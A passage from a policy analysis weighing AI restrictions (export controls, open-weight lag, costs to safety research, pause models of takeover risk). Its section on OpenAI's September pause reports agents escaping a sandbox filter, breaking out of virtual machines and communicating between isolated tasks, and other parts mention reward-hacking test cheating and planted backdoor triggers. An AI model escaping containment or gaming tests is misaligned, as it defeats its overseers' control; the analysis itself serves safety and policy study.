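The controls seem to have had more effect on infrastructure. McGuire found no evidence of any large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran. Moonshot's experience in July 2026 shows that computing capacity was also short within China. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its capacity. Moonshot then planned to publish the weights so that other organisations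 could run the model on their own machines.

### A preserved lead or faster substitutes?

McGuire concludes that the controls are working. Anthropic agrees that a shortage of computing power is what holds back Chinese developers, whose talent it calls world-class. It argues that they stay close to American developers by exploiting loopholes and copying American models. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has an interest in this view, but DeepSeek has also repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint.

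The opposing claim is that the controls pushed China to develop its own versions of technology it could no longer buy. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) draws on policy documents, model releases, GitHub, scientific papers and patents. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and adapting only a small part of them. Chinese developers also took more interest in open models around major American policy announcements. The researchers measured this interest by counting forks, which are copies of a project that developers make to build on. In the weeks around the announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project associated with China and by 0.012 per project associated with the United States.

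This comparison has the same form as the Italian study, with American developers as the comparison group, but its key assumption is much harder to defend because Chinese AI development was already growing quickly for other reasons. Chinese activity might have risen faster even without the announcements, and Jin and colleagues call the result an association. They also trace China's open-innovation policies to 2015 and its policies on technological self-reliance to a five-year plan that preceded the 2022 controls, which suggests that China would have pursued some of this substitution anyway. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models are weaker evidence for substitution than people often suppose, because DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, an American chip designed to comply with the export rules of the time.

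The two claims rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without the controls. McGuire assumes that Chinese companies would have bought American chips in bulk and used them to close the gap. McGuire estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than it could otherwise produce until 2028 or 2029. The other assumption is that Chinese companies would have kept depending on American chips and closed models, with less reason to economise or share their work. Both could be accurate at different dates, since China would have had more computing power in the first few years and perhaps a weaker chip industry and a smaller open ecosystem later. On the present evidence, the loss of computing power is large and well documented, but it is uncertain how much of the substitution the controls caused.

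Whether the controls reduce risk depends on which risk is being considered. Limiting China's supply of chips helps the United States keep its lead. The risk of misuse by small groups, however, depends heavily on how Chinese models are released and hardly at all on the Chinese government's computing power. A company that lacks the chips to serve its customers has one more reason to publish its models' weights, which anyone can then run without safeguards. If the controls encouraged open releases even slightly, they could have increased the risk of misuse while helping to protect the American lead.

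### How long a rule on closed models can withhold a capability

A rule that keeps a closed model off the market no longer limits misuse once an open model can do the same things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched each one's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched where Claude Fable 5.1 had been 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

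Other measures give longer lags.

| What the measure covers | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, 3 December 2026 | About 3 months | Raschka |
| General capability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete, September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cyber capability, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

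Epoch AI calculated its general figure from the same index it uses for China. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted its own general figure to METR's data on task length. The latest cyber estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that SaferAI tested.

Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are, because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. *What comes next with open models* puts the historical range at 6–18 months. Raschka's figure leaves out models that companies have built but not released. Three months is thus a reasonable present estimate for general capability, though it is more likely to be too low than too high. A rule aimed at cyberattacks should use the six-to-seven-month figure.

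The effect of a restriction also depends on the open developer's country. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than Kimi. If the United States banned its own companies from publishing weights, Kimi, the open model closest to the frontier, would remain available.

The lag limits how much risk the rule can prevent on its own. Suppose a closed model would create a constant monthly risk of a serious cyberattack, and an equally capable open model will arrive 6.5 months later with or without the rule. Even a perfectly enforced ban on the closed model prevents only 6.5 months of that risk, which is 54% of the total over one year and 11% over five years. With a lag of three months, the shares are 25% and 5%. Harm from the open model after it arrives belongs to the baseline, since the rule didn't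 cause it. An analyst who counted that harm as displacement and then multiplied it by a high m could wrongly conclude that the ban had backfired.

### What the delay is worth

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), published in June, argued that progress in open models had overtaken the debate about access to Mythos, Anthropic's closed model with strong cyber abilities. This claim was too strong, because AISI had recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, and warned that its results for GLM-5.2 did not predict whether open models would reproduce those jumps. More importantly, a delay of a few months is still useful if people act during it.

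AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get comparable tools without safeguards. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws. If defenders have the model and repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, about 350 are left after three months and about 105 after six and a half. If the rule also withholds the model from defenders, all 1,000 remain when the open model arrives. Whether a short delay has any lasting value can therefore depend on an exception for defenders.

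A flaw counts as repaired only when users have installed the update, because attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If installation takes another month, a lag of three months leaves 500 of the 1,000 flaws exposed, and a lag of six and a half months leaves about 150. Neither lag protects older equipment that nobody updates.

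### When slowing the leader slows its followers

The open model's arrival date, which we have treated as fixed so far, probably depends on the leaders' progress, because followers learn from leaders. Through distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gains part of its ability at much lower cost. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, using millions of exchanges with American models, Axios reported. Followers can also use American algorithms or steal a model's weights. If the leader has nothing new to copy, followers slow down somewhat.

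This spillover works against displacement. The AI Futures Project gives it as one reason for the United States to slow down even without an agreement with China. The group adds that American companies are far from able to keep a determined state out of their systems, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China could obtain it almost immediately. Slowing development while improving security might lengthen the American lead.

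The amount of spillover depends on the type of rule. A ban on releasing new models removes the source for distillation at once. A pause in training leaves existing models on sale, so followers can keep copying them until they reach the same level. A deployment lag like the one in SB 27 could help followers advance sooner if it leads companies to sell new models earlier, because followers could then start learning from those models earlier.

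### Would China need a year to catch up?

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It attributes the difference to China's reliance on distillation and American-discovered algorithms. If the lead is six months, China would catch up in six months at its full speed, so taking twelve implies that it would lose half its speed. The table shows how this loss varies with the lead and the catch-up time, leaving aside any deliberate effort by China to speed up.

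| American lead at the halt | China keeps full speed | Keeps three quarters | Keeps half | Keeps a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Raschka's measure) | 3 months | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 months (middle of the AI Futures Project's range) | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average since 2023) | 7 | 9 | 14 | 28 |
| 14 months (Epoch AI's largest gap) | 14 | 19 | 28 | 56 |

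If China depends on the United States for half its speed, a year is a slightly cautious estimate with the seven-month average. With Raschka's three months, that share would have to be three quarters for a year to be right.

Nobody has measured that dependence. The accusations of distillation suggest it is substantial, but they don't show how much slower Chinese developers would be without it. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a different explanation from people the author spoke to, which is that DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap with further training. To the extent this is right, much of the copying takes place within China and would continue after an American halt.

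China's lag can also be estimated roughly from computing power. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If China had to match American training runs by computing power alone, and its own runs grew at that rate, it would take about 14 months to close a fivefold gap and about 19 to close a ninefold gap. Better Chinese algorithms would shorten these times, while a continuing chip shortage would lengthen them. McGuire expects Chinese chip production to grow much more slowly than demand. Both estimates are longer than the average lag of seven months, which is consistent with the idea that borrowing from the leader has kept China closer than its own computing power would.

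How long China would take to catch up also depends on which models it has to match. It could keep distilling the American models already on sale, so it would probably match the best public ones in little more than the present lag. Matching the unreleased models inside American companies would take longer unless someone stole them. A year is plausible for the unreleased models but probably too long for the public ones. Anyone whose case for a halt depends on the one-year figure should check whether the case still holds at six months.

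Most proposals would slow development without halting it, so the lead would last longer than under a halt. Let v be the leader's speed as a fraction of normal, and k the share of the follower's speed that does not depend on the leader. If the two normally advance at the same rate, the gap closes at a rate of k × (1 − v), and the lead lasts for its original length divided by that rate. A leader that is six months ahead and slows to half speed stays ahead for 12 months if the follower is fully independent (k = 1), or 24 months if half the follower's speed depends on the leader (k = 0.5). With a three-month lead, the times are 6 and 12 months.

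## What a restriction costs safety work

A rule that slows the leading developers also affects the people who test their models, look for flaws and build defences. In the formula, S is the risk added when those people get less done. Opponents of restrictions rely heavily on this term, but nobody appears to have measured it for any AI restriction. An estimate has to draw on partial data about each way safety work is lost and on older restrictions in other sciences.

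It helps to split S into two factors:

S = P × f

Without the rule, safety work would lower the risk by P percentage points over the period. The rule prevents a fraction f of that work. If the risk would be 1.5% with no further safety work and 1% with it, P is 0.5 points. A rule that prevents a tenth of the work then adds 0.05 points of risk, which is the value of S in the opening example. The rule in that example removes 0.12 points after displacement, so it would raise the risk overall if f exceeded 24%, unless it also gained time for safety research.

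Multiplying P by f assumes that all safety work is equally valuable. S is smaller than this product if researchers drop their weakest projects first, and much larger if the rule blocks the one test that would have caught a dangerous model. Any estimate of P is close to guesswork, but analysts can try to measure f.

### Six ways to lose safety work

Safety researchers study strong models and now also use them to do research, so losing access can hamper both. IFP describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days improved it by 23%. The experiment covered only one problem and two people, and Anthropic's own researchers ran it. It also compared models with humans, whereas most restrictions would leave researchers with some model. A three-month deployment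 lag without a safety exception, for example, would leave them with the best model of three months ago. Measuring the loss would require giving two teams the same safety problem, one with the newest model and one with the model the rule allows. No such trial appears to exist, though the export order of June 2026 cut some researchers off from two models.

Computing power is easier to count. The natural measure is the change in chip-hours that safety projects receive after a rule takes effect, compared with the trend at companies the rule doesn't cover. Companies publish very little of this data. SB 27's monthly reports would help, but their "risk mitigation" category could combine research with routine monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring already uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. A company could therefore report a rise in safety computing while its safety researchers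 had fewer chips.

A rule can also increase the computing power used for safety work. IFP's version of pacing would encourage companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to serving customers and building applications, or to research on safety and society's defences. In the formula, any resulting gain in computing power for safety belongs under T and should not also lower S.

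The third channel is staff time, measured by the hours that safety staff spend on filings they would not otherwise have written. No such figure seems to be public for California's SB 53 or for the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, so there is little evidence for claims that compliance is crushing safety teams or that it takes none of their time. The available documents suggest a modest burden for the largest developers. OpenAI uses a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both sets of rules, and it overlaps with the company's existing Preparedness Framework. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so some duplicated work is likely.

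Suppose the filings occupy five people full time. In a safety department of 200, they would take up 2.5% of the staff, or almost none if lawyers do the writing. In an organisation with ten safety researchers, they would take up half. This is a good reason for size thresholds like those in the California laws. Some of the time spent on filings also helps safety work, because writing down why a system is safe can expose a gap in the argument.

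Researchers outside AI companies face legal risk because testing a model for dangerous behaviour can break its terms of use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend targeted safe harbours to protect good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established best practice to be protected, and policymakers would have to draft the protection so that nobody escapes liability for real harm. Brundage and colleagues also report that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the rest.

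Much of this loss therefore exists already and belongs in the baseline. A restriction adds to it only by creating new legal risk, for example by making it an offence to run a kind of system that researchers need to study. A survey could count the projects that researchers abandoned or left unpublished on legal advice before and after a rule. It would be cheap but would probably understate the problem, because people who never started a project may not think of it as abandoned.

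Delayed testing is the fifth channel. Before a model's release, outside specialists often attack it to find its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI says its voluntary work with the US and British governments' AI testers led to stronger safeguards against biological misuse and quick repairs of security flaws. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October 2026. A rule that kept such testers out would leave flaws open for longer. An analyst could count the extra days and weight them by each flaw's severity. But a rule does much less damage if it delays the model's release by as long as it delays the tests, because customers can't exploit flaws in a model they can't yet use.

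Finally, a rule that requires developers to block cyberattacks will also block some legitimate defensive work, because attackers and defenders both ask how a particular flaw works. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 security questions come from attackers, and that a filter stops 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It refuses 9 attackers and 99 defenders, or 11 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Whether this matters depends on how many of the 99 get their answer elsewhere and how long that takes. We lack good figures for current models. Companies can reduce the problem by giving vetted defenders wider access, but they can also withdraw it. In August 2026, researchers reported losing their access under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*.

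### Two restrictions in biology

Biology has older restrictions with measured effects on research. The first concerns select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regards as severe threats to public health. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened control of them through the USA PATRIOT Act and a 2002 law on bioterrorism. Federal regulations now govern who may possess, use or transfer them, and some agencies have added stricter security programmes, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman proposed that the rules might hinder research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable, as *Pathogen Security* recounts. People now make the same objection to AI restrictions.

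Dias and colleagues tested this in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2010. They compared research papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover, as a control. By most measures the field grew, with more papers each year, more authors and more collaboration between institutions. But turnover among authors also increased, which did not happen for *Klebsiella*. Each paper also cost roughly two to five times as much, judging by the number published per million dollars of US research funding.

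With a fixed budget, doubling the cost per paper would halve output, and a fivefold increase would cut it by 80%. The rules themselves probably did less damage than that. US biodefence funding rose steeply after 2001, and much of a sudden increase goes to new laboratories and newcomers' training before it produces papers, so the cost per paper would have risen for a while even without new rules. Papers are also a poor measure of protection, since a vaccine may take years and produce few of them. The study gives good reason to think that heavy security rules make research less efficient. It does not show that the United States ended up with less countermeasure research than it would otherwise have had, because fear of bioterrorism led to both the rules and the extra funding.

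The second restriction, which President George W. Bush imposed in August 2001, limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could work on new lines with private money, but they had to raise it and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. Fred Gage, a stem-cell researcher at the Salk Institute in San Diego, told the magazine, "I'm limiting my effort in this field."

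*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the policy's effect with difference-in-differences, the method also used in the study of Italy's ChatGPT ban. It used publication records and traced citations between papers to see where scientists were building on the discoveries that opened the field. According to a summary of the study by ITIF (2012), a think tank, American output was 35 to 40 percent below the level expected without the policy.

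The shortfall was largest in the first two years and then shrank. According to Furman and colleagues, the work after 2003 came mainly from researchers at elite American institutions and from Americans with foreign partners. Scientists with money and connections got around the limits more easily than others did. The national total can therefore recover even when there is a lasting loss of independent researchers.

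These numbers apply only loosely to AI. Both biological restrictions applied directly to the research whose output the studies measured. Most proposed AI restrictions apply to capability research and affect safety work unintentionally, so f should usually be lower. A compute cap with a decent safety exception resembles neither case. The closest AI equivalent would be a rule that bars most outsiders from studying the strongest models.

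Recovery would probably also be harder in AI. A stem-cell scientist who lost federal money could look for a private donor, but no donor can provide access to an unreleased model if its developer refuses or the law forbids it. A two-year delay was tolerable in stem-cell research, but several generations of AI models appear in that time, so safety work that arrives two years late may concern systems that nobody uses any more. For AI, the early shortfall is therefore a better guide than the later recovery.

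### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. Training resumed on 1 October, according to KSL, so the pause lasted eleven days for the affected run. It lasted about six days for everything else, since *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision a few hours after a disclosure on 25 September.

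The halt covered evaluation because the tests themselves were part of the danger. To test whether an agent is safe, researchers give it tools and put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment much like the one used in training. If the isolation has a flaw, a model can escape as easily during a test as during training. An exemption for safety testing would have given the company's most capable models a chance to escape before anyone had confirmed that the flaw was fixed.

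Some safety work continued during the halt, and some probably began because of it. OpenAI made more red-teaming a condition of resuming. On 28 September, during the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that it now thinks should precede any large reinforcement learning run. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes how OpenAI's strongest models attacked its new containment. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. This valuable safety work required letting a very capable model use tools, so a law that banned all such use during a pause would have banned it too.

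No public count exists of the safety experiments that stopped, so f is a guess. If half of a company's safety research needs its most capable models with tools, and all of that research stopped for the full eleven days, the company would have lost about 1.5% of a year's safety work. With P at 0.5 points, that adds less than 0.01 points of risk. This is probably an overestimate, because the staff had other useful work to do and the models waiting for tests did not advance in the meantime.

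The earlier slowdown, in July and August, is better documented. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume, and later moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs with its upcoming model, Astra, were still waiting. The company said the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not separate safety research from the rest. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

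In both cases, a company could choose the order in which work resumed and change its mind within days. A legal pause would be less flexible, and a regulator might need weeks to approve an experiment. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge, so better data may follow. A simple log of which safety experiments stopped, for how long, and what their staff did instead would be more useful than any of the estimates in the table below. The table applies each case's loss to the opening example, with P at 0.5 points and no benefit from extra time.

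| Case | Safety work lost (f) | Risk added (S) | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 10% | 0.05 points | −0.07 points |
| A pause like OpenAI's, with half of safety research stopped for eleven days | 1.5% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| A shortfall like that in stem-cell research | 35–40% | 0.18–0.20 | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| A two- to fivefold rise in costs, as for select agents, on a fixed budget | 50–80% | 0.25–0.40 | +0.13 to +0.28 |

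The same rule reduces risk in the first two rows and increases it in the last two. To show that a restriction backfires through lost safety work, an opponent therefore has to argue that it resembles the biological cases more than a short pause. This argument is strong against a broad ban with no exception for researchers, but much weaker against SB 27, which has a safety exception.

### Why a safety exception is hard to write

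Exempting safety research is the obvious way to keep S low, but the same experiment often advances both safety and capabilities, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In August, OpenAI listed better reward models, which score a model's answers during training, among its alignment measures. A reward model that catches cheating makes the trained model safer and also better at real tasks, because a programming agent that cannot pass its tests by cheating has to write code that works. Training a model to be honest about its limitations also makes it both safer and more useful, since customers will give more work to a model that reports when it is stuck.

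Intent doesn't settle the matter either, because a researcher who wants to prevent cheating may still produce a method that speeds up the next model. The AI Futures Project points out that companies also know more than a regulator about what a given experiment contributes. A regulator who sees only a project description would have to trust the companies, which have the most to gain from the exemption.

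An exemption for safety research also weakens the rule in proportion to how much of that research advances capabilities. In an example from the AI Futures Project, 25% of computing power goes to safety research and 5% to capability research. The project assumed that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of capability research. A fifth of the safety computing would then act as capability computing, and the company would progress as if its limit were 10%. If that share were three fifths, the effective limit would be 20%, four times the nominal one. Nobody knows the real share, and it would rise if companies moved borderline projects into the safety category.

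Leaving out the exemption also has a drawback. In the temporary pause that the group suggests as a first step, any chip not serving outside customers would sit idle, so a company could not run safety experiments on its own hardware. The group admits this and would like to allow safety research, but says that doing so would complicate a rule whose main advantage is simplicity. That seems acceptable for a pause of a few weeks, but over a year, f could approach or exceed the stem-cell figure.

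### A minimum share for safety, with published results

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a way to avoid most of these judgements. A company would have to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety research and publish the results and code, or else give that computing power to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety. The regulator would mostly check whether the company had published the work and would rarely have to decide whether it counted as safety research.

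Requiring companies to publish exempted research reduces what they gain from cheating. Suppose a $10 million experiment would give a company a method worth $30 million in extra profit as long as rivals don't have it. Under an ordinary safety exemption, the company can label the experiment safety research and come out $20 million ahead. If it must publish the method, rivals can adopt it at once, so the company still pays $10 million but loses most of the advantage. It would do better to use the chips for permitted work that helps it privately, or for real safety research that earns it some credit. Publication also makes blatant violations easy for outsiders to notice.

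Companies would still have some incentive to cheat, though less than under a private exemption. A company that knows it will publish a method in two months can use it until then. Some results mainly help the company that produced them, because they depend on its own data or model design. A method that improves every company's models may also be worth publishing if it makes customers buy more AI.

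Openness can make safety research less relevant, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. The most useful safety experiments often run on a company's newest model and its production code. If everything must be public, the company will keep its best algorithms out of those experiments so that they don't leak, and researchers will study an older or simplified system. Their findings may not hold for the newest model.

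The group proposes a compromise. Companies would publish all results by default, and all code apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the complete records and ensure that any progress on capabilities became public. The share would start at around 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capabilities, and would rise to perhaps 25% once the arrangement seemed to produce more safety than capability. Regulators could also forbid safety research outside this share, so that nobody had to classify the rest.

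That last option could do harm by pushing confidential safety work, such as tests of a particular model's defences, into a budget where publication is the default. Detailed results of such tests can help attackers. Publishing also sends any capability progress abroad along with the safety findings. If foreign developers depend on American research for part of their speed, that shortens the lead the restriction was meant to preserve. The auditors' instructions would have to cover both kinds of dangerous findings, which would bring back some of the case-by-case judgement that publication was meant to remove.

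The group considers another version competitive with its own. Companies would keep their safety research private, while auditors checked that it was safety research and estimated the value to the company of any capability insights. Regulators would adjust the minimum accordingly. The research would stay relevant because researchers could use the real systems, but this version relies on the assessment that the public version avoids.

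In either version, the benefit depends on what companies would have spent anyway. A 5% minimum adds one percentage point at a company that spends 4% and nothing at one that spends 6%. Most companies don't publish the share they spend on safety research, so nobody can say yet whether the starting level would require any more of it.

### Small models for outside researchers

A different kind of rule would give safety researchers new models to study. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that any company releasing a frontier model must also release a small "analog" of it. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the original and would be trained with the same data and objectives, then distilled from the large model. The company would publish the analog's weights under a permissive licence within one to three months of deploying the large model, after checking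 that the analog did not enable misuse.

The proposal depends on safety methods carrying over from small models to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment with steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with half a billion parameters and found a vector that suppressed it. They then translated the vector for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and for a model of a different design with 3 billion. In both, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. In a second experiment, vectors transferred from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion reproduced the effects of vectors made for the larger model.

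These results are encouraging, but the largest step in size is eightfold. An analog at 5% of the original's size would require a twentyfold step, and one at 0.5% would require a two-hundredfold step. The experiments also changed behaviours that the small models already had. A model with 1% of the parameters of OpenAI's research agent would probably not have found the gap in the company's internet filter, so researchers could not have used it to study that kind of escape.

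Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. About $70,000 of this pays for the initial training, and most of the rest pays for distillation and safety training. The 0.1% figure looks optimistic because, as they acknowledge, computing cost rises roughly in line with the number of parameters when the training data stay the same. An analog within their size limits would therefore need 0.5% to 5% of the original's training computation. They reply that the analog can share infrastructure such as data annotation and training pipelines with the main run. Sharing these saves staff time and preparation, but the chips still have to process all the data again for the smaller model. For a $1 billion training run, the analog would cost $5 million to $50 million, compared with $1 million at 0.1%. A company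 would choose the smallest analog the law allowed because it is the cheapest, but it is also the least useful to researchers.

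## When slower development gives safety research more effect

A restriction that prevents some safety research may also give researchers more time before dangerous AI systems arrive. The risk they remove in that extra time is T, the last term in the formula, and most of the case for pacing depends on it. Nobody has measured T, but the economist Li Gan models it for a single developer in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), using a 12-month limit on delay to represent pressure from rivals.

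Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The harm it models is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so the results don't carry over to biological or cyber misuse. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

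### State hazard and step hazard

The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, if it has not happened yet. Its two sources are state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in use, since each month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

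hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−G)

F is capability, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. At capability F, the state hazard is h(F) and the step hazard is k(F). G is accumulated safety knowledge. Gan calls it S, but S here already means the risk added by lost safety work. Gan measures knowledge by its effect, so adding 0.69 to G halves both kinds of hazard at every later capability level.

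Suppose a developer takes one month to pass through some range of capability, with a state hazard of 0.4% and a step hazard of 0.6%. At half speed, it takes two months. The step hazard stays at 0.6% because the developer passes through the same range, but the state hazard doubles to 0.8%. The total rises from 1.0% to 1.4%, so the slower passage is safer only if safety knowledge gained in the meantime cuts the total hazard by more than about 29%.

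### The worked example behind the numbers

In Gan's baseline, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share adds 0.086 to G and removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A year adds 1.03, which cuts later hazard by nearly two thirds (e^(−1.03) ≈ 0.36). The developer in the example above would need about four extra months of research to make the slower passage worthwhile.

Nearly every result depends on this yield, which is a judgement. Gan derived it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered its numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The example assumes an 18-month takeoff, with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover at full speed and about 40% if outside assessors capped each company's risk. Gan treated this fall as the effect of a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start of the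 takeoff, and solved for the yield that would produce it.

The calculation adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff, and a total of H gives a risk of 1 − e^(−H). A 75% risk therefore corresponds to a total of 1.386. Gan's model assumes that a year's research multiplies this total by about 0.36, leaving 0.493. The state hazard during the pause adds 0.018, which brings the new total to 0.511 and the risk to 40%. Because the model assumes the effect of the research, it can't confirm that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk. It is useful for working out what else would follow if the assumption were right.

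The table extends the same calculation to longer pauses. The last column starts from 25%, a figure Gan takes from the forecasting group Samotsvety.

| Pause at the start of takeoff | Later hazard multiplied by | Risk, starting from 75% | Risk, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 year | 0.36 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 years | 0.13 | 18% | 4% |
| 3 years | 0.05 | 8% | 2% |
| 5 years | 0.006 | 3% | 0.7% |

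On these assumptions, the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain would be very valuable but would still leave a large risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If the risk starts at 75%, no pause of this kind, however long, brings it below about 2.7%, because the existing model remains in use throughout.

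Current commitments are much smaller. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this promise hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six generations of models remain before AI becomes critically capable. If each wait stopped all progress for 14 days, and all six came at the start, the 84 days would lower the risk from 75% to about 67%. The real effect would be smaller, because Anthropic can continue its research with the previous model.

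The yield is sensitive to the 40% figure. A year of safety research would multiply later hazard by 0.49 instead of 0.36 if a year's pause left the risk at 50%, and by 0.25 if the pause left it at 30%. A lower starting risk shrinks T in percentage points, but in Gan's model a year's pause still cuts the total hazard by the same proportion, about 63%.

### When slowing adds risk

Whether an extra month is worthwhile depends on how much danger still lies ahead. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan shows that a short pause reduces the total hazard when

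knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead > state hazard of the current model

This rule applies when the developer resumes its old path after the pause. At the start of the baseline takeoff, the left side is 0.086 × 1.386, or 0.119, and the right side is 0.002. The right side grows as AI becomes more capable, and the left side shrinks as less hazard remains. From month 15.9 of the 18, a pause adds risk, because the developer would be keeping a very dangerous system in use to make the short remaining stretch of development safer.

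Slowing development also increases risk if safety research is too unproductive. Gan considers a developer that gives about 15% of its computing power to safety and then trims its capability research. The delay itself reduces risk only if the safety yield is above 16.3% of its baseline value. At that level, a year of safety research at the usual share would remove about 15% of later hazard instead of 64%. Below that level, the longer exposure to risk outweighs the benefit of the extra knowledge. The developer might still reduce risk overall by moving the freed computing power into safety research, but it would reduce risk more by taking the same amount of computing power from customers without slowing capability research.

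If safety research achieves nothing, the harm from delay depends on the rule. Gan finds that a version of the AI Futures Project's minimum shares for customers and safety would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, while a rule that makes developers use older models for their research would raise it by 16.8 points. Both settings involve a year of delay in the baseline, but the second does more harm because most of its delay comes late, when the state hazard is highest.

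Danger must also rise with capability for slower development to give safety research more effect. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan describes a case in which every level of capability is equally dangerous and the only hazard is state hazard. Safety knowledge then grows at the same rate over time on a fast path as on a slow one, so the hazard on any given date is the same on both, and the slow path accumulates more hazard because it lasts longer. Delay is useful because it lets knowledge accumulate before the most dangerous systems exist. Gan's baseline builds in much of this benefit by placing three quarters of the full-speed hazard in the second half of the capability range, which takes only the last three months.

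### Why halving research gains only four months

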